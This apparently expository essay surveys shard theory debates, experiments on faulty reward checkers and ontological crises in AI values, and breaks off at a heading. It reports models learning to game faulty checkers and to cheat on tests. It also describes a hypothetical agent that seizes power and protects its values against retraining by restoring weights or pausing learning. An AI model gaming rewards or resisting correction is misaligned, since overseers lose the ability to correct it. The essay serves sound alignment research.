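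When Turner first asked what a labelling error would do, he imagined a labeller who rewards 99 per cent of approaches to cut gems but only 90 per cent of approaches to uncut ones, or who is grumpy for the first five minutes and rewards too little. The agent would come to like cut gems slightly more, which doesn't seem fatal. Wentworth pointed out that both labellers fail to reward something good. He thinks the dangerous error is to reward something bad, such as convincing fake gems made of glass.

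Experiments on language models support him. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a program that rewarded correct answers, and then deliberately introduced faults into the program. When it rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as they would have without the fault. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm. When the program accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled.

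The researchers also made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports the results. With a correct checker, the model got 85.6 per cent of the sums right at the first attempt. When the word was "Certainly", it got 64.3 per cent, and when it was "python", 0.6 per cent. In the "python" case, the model had learned to write something that looked like computer code, followed by an arbitrary number, rather than add the word to its usual working.

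The size of the error did not reliably predict the damage, because a fault that very rarely mattered at the start could still cause complete collapse. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought, multiplied by how often the model already produced the trigger. A fault that worked only half the time did not cause collapse, because the trigger then brought too little extra reward. So a false reward matters only if the model already does what earns it, at least occasionally. This supports both Turner's claim that an absent pattern can't be reinforced and Wentworth's claim that a simple pattern in the errors is enough.

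*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that Egashira and colleagues inserted their errors by hand, and errors that occur naturally vary in their effects. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained with a language model as judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into giving empty answers. In another, some bad computer programs passed the tests, and training reward rose by 8.37 points while performance on separate tests hardly changed. All these experiments also measure behaviour, and a model can learn to exploit a fault without having a value about the fault or the checker.

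### Does the better-fitting concept win everything?

In the hundred-stone example, the labelling concept matches the rewards slightly better than "diamond" does. The two sides disagree about how much influence that advantage brings.

Pope expected training to produce a large ensemble of shards, each with a slightly different interpretation of "diamond", rather than one shard replacing another. The agent might then prefer nicely cut diamonds to giant slabs of pure diamond, because the human labellers did. Wentworth doubted that an ensemble would help. He expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with how well it predicted the rewards, measured in bits, so a shard that exploited even a few mistakes would far outweigh its rivals. If a group of similar shards held enough of the total weight, it would control the agent's behaviour regardless of the other shards.

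A rule's share of influence depends greatly on whether influence grows exponentially or in proportion to reward. Suppose an agent always follows one of two rules. The diamond rule earns 50 rewards on the hundred stones, and the labelling rule earns 60. If influence were proportional to reward, the labelling rule would have about 55 per cent of it and the diamond rule 45. Now suppose the agent weighs the two rules as explanations of the labels, as probability theory prescribes. The labelling rule predicts every label with certainty. A diamond rule that allows for a 10 per cent error rate assigns probability 0.9 to each of 90 labels and 0.1 to each of the other ten. Multiplied together, these probabilities favour the labelling rule by more than a hundred trillion to one.

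Turner objected that reward training isn't prediction, so this kind of reasoning needn't apply. But some reward learning works much like prediction. Biologists use the *replicator equation* to describe how the mix of types in a population changes. In this equation, the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes that the equation is mathematically a form of probabilistic updating. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that certain reward-learning rules approach the same equation as their steps become very small.

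Ordinary policy gradient training can behave differently. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, an AI safety group's study of a simple agent that chooses among a few options, the update to each option is proportional to its advantage times its current probability. A rare option therefore grows slowly, however good it is. For two options, if the better one has probability x and earns Δ more reward, the logarithm of its odds grows at these rates:

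- Replicator equation: Δ
- Policy gradient: 2x(1 − x)Δ

The labelling rule earns 0.1 more per stone. If it starts with a 1 per cent share, it takes about 46 units of time to catch up with the diamond rule under the replicator equation and about 540 under policy gradient. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, it takes about 69 and 5,060. Starting with a tenth of the share therefore multiplies the catch-up time by nearly ten under policy gradient but only by about 1.5 under the replicator equation, so an early lead for the diamond rule matters much more under policy gradient.

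An early lead does not always last. Geodesic modelled a choice between solving tasks honestly, which works 80 per cent of the time, and cheating, which always works. When cheating started out rare, the agent first learned to solve tasks honestly, then switched to cheating if training went on long enough. When two options earned the same reward, whichever started ahead stayed ahead. Geodesic warns that these models don't prove that language models behave the same way. The options in these models also compete for a fixed total of probability, whereas in the hundred-stone example the diamond weight and the fake weight can both grow.

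Turner guessed that the penalty for mistakes is proportional to how common they are, while a concept's disadvantage grows exponentially with its distance from what the agent already represents. That would favour "diamond" over a new concept of the labeller. He conceded that if Wentworth were right about exponential growth, his particular account would probably fail even without labelling errors, because a few shards would then control most situations. Wentworth conceded that exponential growth wasn't obvious, but said his argument didn't depend on it. He suggested that long training on varied data might be enough to make the agent care about the proxy, or that training might be so efficient that shards which fit imperfectly die out.

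Another commenter questioned whether an early lead would matter much in a very large network, since each update changes the network only slightly. The order in which it learns things may then matter less, and training may end up promoting every concept that fits. Turner replied that an agent doesn't search through all the ways to get reward, because what it gets rewarded for depends on what it tries.

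Turner cares about this because he expects an agent's shards eventually to reach something like a bargain, in which each shard above some minimum strength gains roughly in proportion to its strength. A diamond shard with 45 per cent of the influence would then still get a great many diamonds made, but one with a hundred-trillionth would get none.

### Which cases the feedback has to cover

Part of the disagreement came from confusing two demands on the people who give the rewards. Both sides accept that the feedback must be good in the situations the agent meets in training. Turner said that designing such feedback might take considerable skill, and Wentworth's convincing fakes show why. Turner denies that the feedback must also be right about every situation the agent could imagine.

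That second demand arises if the agent searches for whatever plan its reward function would score highest. It might think of hiding a diamond from the cameras, or of using a fake that no labeller had ever seen, and one plan scored too high would be enough to mislead it. Turner considers it hopeless to write a reward function without such errors. But in his story the agent judges plans with its own diamond concept and doesn't consult the reward function. The function's errors about plans the agent never carries out produce no updates. In the hundred-stone calculation, too, only the hundred stones the agent met contribute to the sums.

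One commenter thought this was still a demanding requirement. If many similar concepts lie close together, as they might for something as complicated as human values, accidentally rewarding the agent for a few pieces of cubic zirconia could shift a value slightly towards a neighbouring concept. These shifts could add up without ever causing a noticeable conflict. Turner answered that even then, trainers need to choose rewards carefully only until the agent is smart enough to steer its own training.

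Correct feedback can also fit more than one concept. Wentworth noted that nothing in Turner's training run rewards the agent for creating diamonds, so it could learn to want diamonds near it, and even to dislike diamonds far away. He suggested rewarding it for the total amount of diamond in its surroundings. Turner agreed that trainers could add this, but thought a desire to acquire diamonds would probably extend to making them anyway. He compared this to his own wish to see people build giant solar collectors around stars, although nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

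In a later paper, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had a model write answers under one prompt and then trained it on correct answers under a different prompt. The model became more likely to cheat on tests, even though every outcome in the training data was right. In the reasoning that accompanied those answers, the model mentioned a test case half the time and stated an intention to pass the tests 32 per cent of the time. The training had apparently reinforced some of the thinking behind the answers as well as the answers themselves.

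## The objection that a goal loses its meaning when the agent's concepts change

Turner, Soares and Wentworth argue about which concept a value attaches to during training. Suppose training goes as Turner hopes, and the agent's behaviour comes to depend on its concept of diamond. As the agent keeps learning, its best account of the world may eventually contain no such concept. Its goal may then have no clear meaning, however well training attached it to the original concept.

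Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines this objection for agents with an explicit goal. An *ontology* is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. De Blanc assumes that the goal is a *utility function*, which assigns every possible state in that ontology a number for how desirable it is. A programmer who writes this function by hand has to understand the states it covers, which is easy if the programmer designed the ontology but may be impossible if the agent learned it. Yet an agent that could never change its ontology wouldn't be very powerful. So de Blanc considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later replaces it with a better one.

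In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers can state the goal in terms of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them. The agent now predicts the world better, but its utility function needs an input that its new model doesn't supply. It has to translate the goal into its new ontology before it can plan to achieve it.

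The agent could avoid this problem if its goal referred only to its own sensations, because a camera image or a reward signal remains available whatever theory explains it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, for example, maximises the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent care about what it changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, he argues, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines an agent that earns reward whenever smiling faces appear on its video input. If capable, such an agent would probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there.

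Shard theorists can't use this escape either, because they expect a trained agent to value things in its world model.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc works with a simple kind of ontology, the *finite state model*, which has a fixed number of hidden states that the agent never sees directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the action. It then produces an observation with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A model therefore consists of a table T of transition probabilities for each action and a single table A of observation probabilities. The possible actions and observations are the same in every model because they belong to the agent's body.

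Call the old model O0 and the new one O1. The agent has utilities only for the states of O0. De Blanc looks for a map φ (the Greek letter phi) from new states to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so it may match a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U1(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · U0(old state)

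Most possible maps between the two models would be absurd. De Blanc wants the right one to depend on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, the map should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other. To simulate the new model, one translates a new state into the old model with φ, takes an action there, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations.

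To measure how close two predictions are, de Blanc uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which scores how badly one probability distribution Q approximates another distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero when the two agree. If P makes an outcome certain and Q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. It grows without limit as Q's probability for that outcome approaches zero. De Blanc treats each model's own tables as P and the simulation of them as Q. He chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise this total, in which each D adds up the divergences over all starting states:

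Σ over actions D(T1 ‖ φ⁻¹T0φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σ over actions D(T0 ‖ φT1φ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹)

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, so the sizes of the tables would not match. His prose describes the formula without the extra maps.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, but stepping past either end leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while every other place has 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks the agent should still stand at the right end or, less plausibly, one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

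His program started from random maps and gradually improved them. Different runs settled on different solutions, so he kept the best of ten. The table shows the resulting map and its effect on the agent's goal. The last two columns follow from his published maps. One shows the effect on a different goal, which is to stand in the second place from the left. The other shows the probability that the old model, used as a simulator, assigns to the true result of a step to the right.

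| New place | Old place it maps to | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "second place" | Probability given to the true result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

No map between the two corridors could be exact, because walking from one end to the other takes four steps in the new corridor and three in the old one. The best map matches the ends and splits the new corridor's middle place about evenly between the old corridor's two middle places. As intuition suggests, the right end keeps its utility of 1 and all other places have 0.

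But the ends are easy to match because the agent can see them. If φ mapped the right end to any other place, the old model would predict the wrong observation there, and the divergence would be large. The agent can't tell the middle places apart by what it sees. If its goal were to stand in the second place, it would still prefer place 2, but it would now give the middle of the corridor half the utility, merely because the corridor has one more place than it thought. De Blanc wanted goals that go beyond what the agent observes, but his example gives weaker support for translating such goals than for translating the one he chose.

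He calls the method ad hoc and says he wants to open the question rather than settle it. The method covers only finite state models, so it doesn't apply to his own temperature example, and searching for the maps becomes infeasible when the ontologies are large. He leaves open what to do about new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models. He also questions his decision to separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state the world is in. A programmer could instead specify one large model, give utilities to some of its states, and let the agent generalise to the rest.

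Some commenters on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong post about the paper, were sceptical. One thought it far too early to look for specific algorithms when the philosophical problems were so hard. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and worried that its asymmetry might make an agent's changes of ontology behave oddly. De Blanc's total is symmetric, because swapping the two models only swaps the two terms he adds together. But he gives no reason for choosing this measure over others, and a different one could divide the middle of the corridor differently.

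### Diamonds without a label

De Blanc's method needs a state-by-state description of both models. A designer may not have one for a model the agent learned itself, which makes the problem harder.

In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked for a description of a program that would create about as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. MIRI's strict standard for the diamond problem, which Turner declined to adopt, comes from this challenge. Yudkowsky chose diamonds because they have a short definition. The score is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values or from a shortage of computing power.

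In a simplified version of the problem, the computer is sealed off from the world and the agent faces no other agents like itself. Yudkowsky thinks the main difficulty left is *ontology identification*, which means linking a utility function to a world model when nobody knows in advance what the model will look like. He analyses it in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the online reference site Arbital. People might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since something unknown may underlie quarks. Even if they did, they might not know how the agent's model represents diamonds.

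AIXI illustrates the difficulty with representation. It considers every computer program that could generate its observations and favours short programs that predict well. One of them may contain a model of the surroundings accurate to the atom, but designers can interpret only the program's final output, such as the predicted webcam image. Nothing inside the program is labelled "diamond", and there is no general rule for counting the diamonds that arbitrary code represents. Soares runs into the same problem when he asks how to score an agent by the diamond it creates, because the scorer has to find the atoms inside a program. He thinks any detailed model of a world with diamonds probably has parts that roughly correspond to atoms, though the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

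*Model-based Utility Functions (2011)* suggests that designers specify the objects they care about and the agent then looks for matching structures in its learned model. If it finds none, it fails or keeps looking. LessWrong's fuller copy of Yudkowsky's article, *Ontology identification*, says such a search might look for objects made of six smaller things of one kind and six of another, each bound to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. The agent could search again whenever its representation changed. This would work only if designers limited the agent to kinds of model they understood, such as networks of causes and effects. The agent could also ask its programmers about doubtful matches, but it would first need to find "programmers" in its new model, and the same change might have made them just as hard to find.

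Even when old and new concepts match well, an agent can still face a choice about what to value. Suppose an agent that values diamonds discovers neutrons and learns that carbon-14 atoms have two more of them than ordinary carbon atoms but form the same bonds. It must then settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, but he could include that clause only because he already knew about neutrons. De Blanc's method would give carbon-14 the value of whichever old state it best matched, so the fit of a simulation would determine what the agent valued. Yudkowsky compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees once people describe a person in terms of brain regions and mental abilities. He thinks that translating a value into new concepts can itself be a value judgement.

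He also expects the problem to arise long before an AI discovers new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at different levels of detail, thinking about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would need to translate its goal as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Values that exist in someone else's model

Wentworth framed this as a problem about helping people. In *The Pointers Problem*, he models a person as an ideal reasoner whose world model consists mostly of *latent variables*, which the person infers but doesn't observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. People's values depend on these variables. For example, someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and not just want to believe it, even though they will never find out.

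The variables a person values belong to that person's model of the world, and they may not correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do to help.

An AI might try to avoid the problem by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They would give low ranks to worlds in which mass graves appear in the news, but the AI might conclude only that they prefer genocides to go unreported. If it asked them to rank its possible actions instead, they would have to predict the effects, and they might be unable to represent some actions in their model of the world, as a premodern thinker might have been unable to represent genetic engineering. The AI can't learn everything people value from their behaviour either, because their choices can't show how much they care about strangers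 whose lives those choices will never affect.

An AI that plans with the person's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong. If it plans with a better model, that model may not define the things the person values. De Blanc's agent has the same problem when it replaces its own ontology, but here the old ontology is the person's and the new one is the AI's. A map between the two, like De Blanc's, would be a natural tool, but finding it requires both models, and neither the AI nor its designers can read the person's model directly.

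Wentworth thinks the problem is less severe for some concepts than for "ghost". Examining one tree gives an observer information about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. His later work on *natural latents* tries to specify exactly which concepts have this property.

### An agent that never gives up its ontology

One reply is that the crisis cannot happen to a certain kind of agent. Suppose the programmers list every world the agent will ever consider possible, give each a starting probability, and define the utility function over the same list. Learning then only shifts probability among the listed worlds. Strange data may leave the agent more and more confused, or it may find a listed world that reproduces the data. In either case the utility function still applies without translation. De Blanc's practical proposal comes close to this design,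 because before turning the agent on he would translate the utility function into every ontology it might adopt.

Yudkowsky's article describes what such an agent might do. AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI, considers only worlds made of classical atoms. Its model represents carbon as an object of type 6, and its utility is the number of type-6 objects with bonds to exactly four others. Then it sees the results of quantum experiments. No world of classical atoms behaves like that by itself, so the simplest explanation it can consider is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to maximise diamond in the outer world where it believes the computer stands. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what it would do as a result. He adds that an agent that gives no probability to worlds without basic carbon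 atoms behaves exactly like one that believes in such worlds but doesn't care what happens there.

So the reply is right that the goal stays well defined, since the agent's decisions still depend on its diamond concept. But those decisions no longer lead to diamonds. A fixed ontology protects a value only if the ontology was close enough to the truth at the start. Soares warns against assuming it was, since scientists once thought reality was Newtonian.

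### Which premises fit a trained network

Shard theory is about networks that learn from data and reward. Unlike the agents in the argument, these networks needn't contain a utility function that could become undefined. A trained network's behaviour is tied to diamonds by a set of weights on whatever internal pattern represents them, and the network always produces some output. For example, the two-feature agent with a diamond weight of 3 and a shininess weight of 0 approaches a diamond with probability 0.95. If later learning halved the diamond feature's response to diamonds, and nothing else changed, the probability would fall to 0.82. If the feature stopped responding to diamonds, the probability would be 0.5, the same as for any other object. If the feature began to respond fully to cut glass, the agent would approach glass with probability 0.95. The agent would keep acting in each case,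 which might make the change harder to notice than a true crisis.

De Blanc's agent also swaps one complete model for another, while training changes a network's weights in many small steps. Old and new concepts can overlap for a while, so the network's behaviour may carry over from the old to the new. The behaviour may still fail to carry over, because small changes can add up to a large one.

Another difference is that the agent in the temperature example learns quantum physics after someone has fixed its goal, while the agent in Turner's training run would learn from human images and text before it received any reward. Human text already covers protons, quantum fields and cubic zirconia, so a discovery about what carbon is made of seems unlikely to threaten the agent's diamond value. However, Yudkowsky's point about more efficient representations still applies, because a network can reorganise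 its concepts without learning any new physics.

Anyone who wants to write a goal into the network by hand also still faces the problem of unknown representation. If shard theory is right, reward training avoids this problem, because no engineer has to locate the concept that reward strengthens. But that concept belongs to the network, so it may still not match the human one. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a severe mismatch, in which an AI that cared about keeping "humans" around, under its own alien conception of them, would readily replace people with something that used fewer resources.

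A poor match would do less harm in Turner's agent, which only has to make a lot of diamonds, than in a diamond maximiser, which might pursue a single badly translated state.

Nobody writes down a trained network's goal, so there is no definition to go out of date, but there is also no standard to check the result against. De Blanc could tell that his method had worked because he had stated the goal himself and could check which end of the corridor scored 1. For a trained network, people can only compare the agent's behavior before and after its concepts changed. If the agent had never encountered carbon-14 before the change, its earlier behavior would not show whether its goal covered carbon-14.

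## Shard theory's answer to changing concepts

Turner's diamond story continues well after the agent has learned to reliably walk up to diamonds. As the tasks get harder, its world model keeps growing. Eventually the agent understands its own training, waits until it can seize power, and acts to preserve its values. Turner says it's fine in this story if the AI kills everyone, because he is only asking whether an AI that cared about diamonds when it was stupid would still care about them once it was smart.

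He thinks it would, partly because of how training treats new concepts and partly because of the agent's own foresight. Shard theorists also point to people, who mostly go on loving their families after learning that families are made of atoms.

### Why new concepts might not take over

As the agent learns, its world model may come to contain concepts that no person has. Turner expects the diamond concept to keep its influence because each new reward reinforces it. Since the agent already earns the reward, a newer concept has little to add. Turner calls this "job security" for the diamond concept and attributes it to gradient starvation.

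*Gradient starvation* occurs when a network learns to rely on one feature and then gets too little signal to learn others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and illustrated it with pictures of cats and dogs, which the researchers altered so that light intensity revealed which animal was shown. The network relied on the light, even though the pictures still showed the animals' whiskers and shapes.

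*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains the mechanism. Error drives learning, and once one feature is enough for a network to classify an example correctly, that example produces almost no error. In one test, the researchers trained a network to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both axes. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it learned to use only the horizontal axis, and longer training didn't change that. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified network with two features whose learning interacts, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

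Both papers study classifiers that learn from labelled examples, whereas Turner's agent learns from reward. Starvation also protects whichever feature gets ahead, so if the agent's behaviour had become attached to glitter, starvation would make it harder for the concept of a diamond to replace it.

Something similar can happen to the two-feature agent under policy gradient. Suppose its diamond weight has reached 5, so it approaches a diamond with probability 0.993. A new concept then appears in its world model and is active for exactly the same objects. Each diamond now adds p(1 − p), or 0.0066, to both weights. The new concept needs about 475 diamonds to reach a weight of 1, and by then the diamond weight is 6. If both concepts had been present from the start, the new one would have reached a weight of 1 after six diamonds.

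But the diamond weight hardly changes either. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves, under one technical assumption, that the policy gradient update shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes nearly certain. With some training methods, the update reaches zero sooner. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), which uses "gradient starvation" in a different sense, studies a method that scores each attempt against the average of its group. If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from that group. In one run with groups of four, 69 per cent of the recorded groups produced no update. So once the agent finds diamonds reliably, further rewards do little to strengthen the diamond concept, and its advantage comes mostly from the weight it already has.

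That advantage also depends on the concept staying intact. Suppose self-supervised learning reorganises the world model and the diamond feature now responds half as strongly. The agent approaches diamonds with probability 0.92, and each diamond adds 0.070 to the new concept's weight, about ten times as much as before, but only 0.035 to the old one's, so the new concept can take over the old one's role. While rewards continue, only concepts that are active when the agent earns reward can gain weight, which limits what can take over. Once rewards stop, that limit disappears. The weights stay as they are if all learning stops too, but if the agent keeps learning by prediction alone, its concepts can keep changing while nothing adjusts the weights that connect them to its behaviour.

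One commenter on Turner's essay found the starvation argument plausible but was nervous about it. The commenter suggested that the agent's own wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing stopping it from moving to more effective and more alien concepts. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, agreed that starvation might not work as he had described.

### Typical diamonds

A value may survive a change of concepts more easily if it doesn't depend on an exact boundary. Turner's agent, which favours typical diamonds, doesn't have to decide whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count, because it can make all its diamonds from ordinary carbon. Its new ontology only has to include the clear cases.

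Clear-cut concepts may be easy to identify again after an agent's ontology changes. A commenter on Soares's post argued that a language model contains so much information about diamonds, from their crystal structure to their price, that only one concept in any other ontology would fit all of it well. The commenter compared this to finding Newtonian physics inside relativistic quantum theory, where it appears as the special case of large, slow objects.

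The boundary matters more to an agent that wants as many diamonds as it can get. If some borderline material were much easier to make, the agent would have to decide how much of it was worth one clear diamond, and its answer might change when its concept did. Turner's own training run deliberately pushes the agent towards being a diamond maximiser. For example, the trainers penalise it for choosing two diamonds for certain and reward it for choosing an even chance of five.

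### An agent that guards its values

Turner expects the agent to start protecting its values once it can predict its own behaviour. It would learn to predict its behaviour because its other predictions depend on it. His example is a person who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. If the person plans to walk past the bag on the way out and can't foresee the craving, they will wrongly predict that they'll leave without eating. In the same way, the agent would learn to predict how further training will change it. It would then reject a plan that made it care less about diamonds, because it would expect that plan to result in fewer diamonds.

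An AI could protect its values in ways people can't. It could test an update on a copy of itself, restore an earlier version of its weights if its values had shifted, or pause its learning.

A simpler way of protecting values may not need any reflection. *peligrietzer's shortform* describes trying ketamine before studying maths. Reward strengthens the habit directly, but the experience also teaches the person what the habit leads to. If a powerful shard opposes those results, the person becomes disinclined to repeat it. Because reward changes behaviour gradually, an agent can often try something once without much risk to its values.

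Foresight can also work against an agent's existing values. Turner defines *value drift* as a substantial change, caused by reward, in the balance of power among the shards active in everyday situations. He imagines Alice, an atheist, dating Rick, who is religious. Her wish to please Rick favours plans that end in her conversion, but her other values would oppose an open plan to convert. Instead, milder reasons to go to church occur to her, such as respect or the chance to spend time with Rick. Going turns out to be rewarding, and eventually she converts.

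A reader objected that all of Alice's shards use the same world model, so if it predicts her conversion, her atheism should count against the plan just as heavily. Turner replied that part of planning may be subconscious, so that some predictions don't reach every shard. If he is right, an agent could contain an accurate prediction of its own drift and still not resist it.

Turner also points out that reward acts on what a learner believes is happening. If kidnappers blindfolded someone and imitated a lollipop by stimulating their tongue with electricity, the person wouldn't come to value electrical stimulation. So in principle, an agent could keep its values despite unwanted rewards by vividly imagining that it had earned the rewards by saving a puppy. Turner admits that people can't really do this. A commenter added that the trick applies only to drift caused by reward, not to drift caused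 by gradual shifts in ontology.

Those shifts are also harder to foresee, because the agent would have to reason about concepts it doesn't have yet. And an agent protects whatever values it has when it becomes able to protect them, so if its diamond concept had already changed for the worse, it would protect the changed one. Before then, only the training process can prevent drift, which is why the doubts about gradient starvation matter.

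### Souls, gods and copies

Most people who stopped believing in immortal souls kept caring about other people. Supporters of shard theory consider this a useful feature of human minds and hope to find out how it works. One participant in a discussion of the theory described such changes as adding new concepts alongside the old ones, with some overlap. Someone who learns that her brother consists of atoms still uses her old concept of him when they have dinner together, so the values attached to that concept stay attached.

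Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that many human values would survive in a much more sophisticated ontology. He thinks someone who objects to betting on principle, for example, would find the principle hard to keep if they came to see every choice under uncertainty as a kind of bet. A commenter replied that betting remains a sensible category, since gambling is far riskier than buying groceries.

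Ngo argues more broadly that human values began as rough rules for satisfying innate drives, which were themselves proxies for reproductive success. Such rules tend to be messy and to fit badly into a better understanding of the world. Philosophers make related arguments, called evolutionary debunking arguments, which cast doubt on people's values because of their evolutionary origins. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that these arguments imply that human values should be drastically revised. They suggest testing AIs with the arguments, because an AI that became misaligned on encountering them would probably be vulnerable to other failures too.

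One of Ngo's critics held that real values always survive a change of ontology. The critic argued that a person who loses a value either redefines it in the new ontology, discovers that they had valued something that went along with it, or realises that it was only a means to something else. The critic also suggested defining values as whatever survives such a change. The claim would then be true of every agent, but it would no longer predict whether a particular agent will go on making diamonds.

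Loss of faith is the hardest case for this view. The critic compared a believer who concludes that God doesn't exist to a boy who comes home to find that his mother hasn't baked the cake she promised. The boy's beliefs have changed, but he still likes cake. Others replied that the boy's liking for cake doesn't depend on this cake's existence, whereas many believers think God is what makes other things good. A devout person might not accept their later, unbelieving self as a continuation of who they are. The critic thought this reaction showed only that religions encourage people to feel that way.

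The same exchange cast doubt on the example of souls. Most medieval people who believed in souls never changed their minds; they died, and people with a different concept of a human being took their place. If so, the example shows that a society can keep a value through such a change, but it is weaker evidence about whether one mind can.

Personal identity raises a further difficulty. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, has argued that people's everyday models treat the self and other people as basic kinds of thing, although physics does not. If someone describes the world in terms of particles, it is unclear what a selfish desire refers to. A commenter on Ngo's argument said he would care a great deal about the people he loves existing in the far future, but very little about people extremely like them. That value assumes there is always a fact about which person is which, but there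 might be no such fact for exact copies.

Human history suggests that values tied to everyday concepts tend to last, because people keep using those concepts. Values that depend on a theory, such as the existence of God, are more at risk when people abandon the theory. Valuing diamonds seems safer because diamond is an everyday concept.

### Translation, conflict and crisis

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent might come to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to miss such a case, where a bargain among shards leaves some of them with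 almost no power.

How far an agent simplifies its values depends on how it weighs simplicity against keeping the values it has. Ngo calls the preference for keeping them *conservatism*. He expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, partly because brains have tighter limits on size and data and so gain more from simplicity, and partly because training changes a network's weights only gradually. But a new situation might trigger the simplification late, as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election.

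A commenter objected that Ngo had conflated several processes. *Translating* a value means working out what it implies at another level of description, without changing the world model. A person who loves Alice and Bob and starts thinking about whole economies will favour economic growth for their sake. An ideal agent would remember that growth was only a means, but people may forget and come to care about growth itself. *Resolving a conflict* means deciding what to do when two values support different actions. A true ontological crisis is a change in the concept that the value relied on.

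All of these could happen to the diamond agent. When it starts to plan in terms of mines and factories, it translates its value. It faces a conflict if it can either go and look at a nearby diamond or take a brief chance to acquire 100 distant ones. Turner expects it to change itself so that it secures the distant diamonds first and looks at the nearby one afterwards, since it then gets both. It faces at least a small crisis when it learns that carbon atoms can have different numbers of neutrons.

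Ngo replied that the cases are hard to keep apart in practice. He and the commenter argued over a person who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute. The commenter said that learning how the rest of the machine works would give the person no reason to change this wish. Ngo answered that the gear might wear down, so the person would have to decide what counts as the same gear, or that the person might realise they cared about whichever gear drives the piston. The commenter saw this last case as the person finding out what they had valued all along. Ngo thinks that new high-level concepts often change the old ones, as Darwin's theory changed what people meant when they called an animal well fitted to its surroundings.

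Turner's argument from foresight works for translation and conflict, because the agent can still count the diamonds each plan would produce. It works less well in a crisis, when the agent is unsure what to count.

### When the agent thinks about itself

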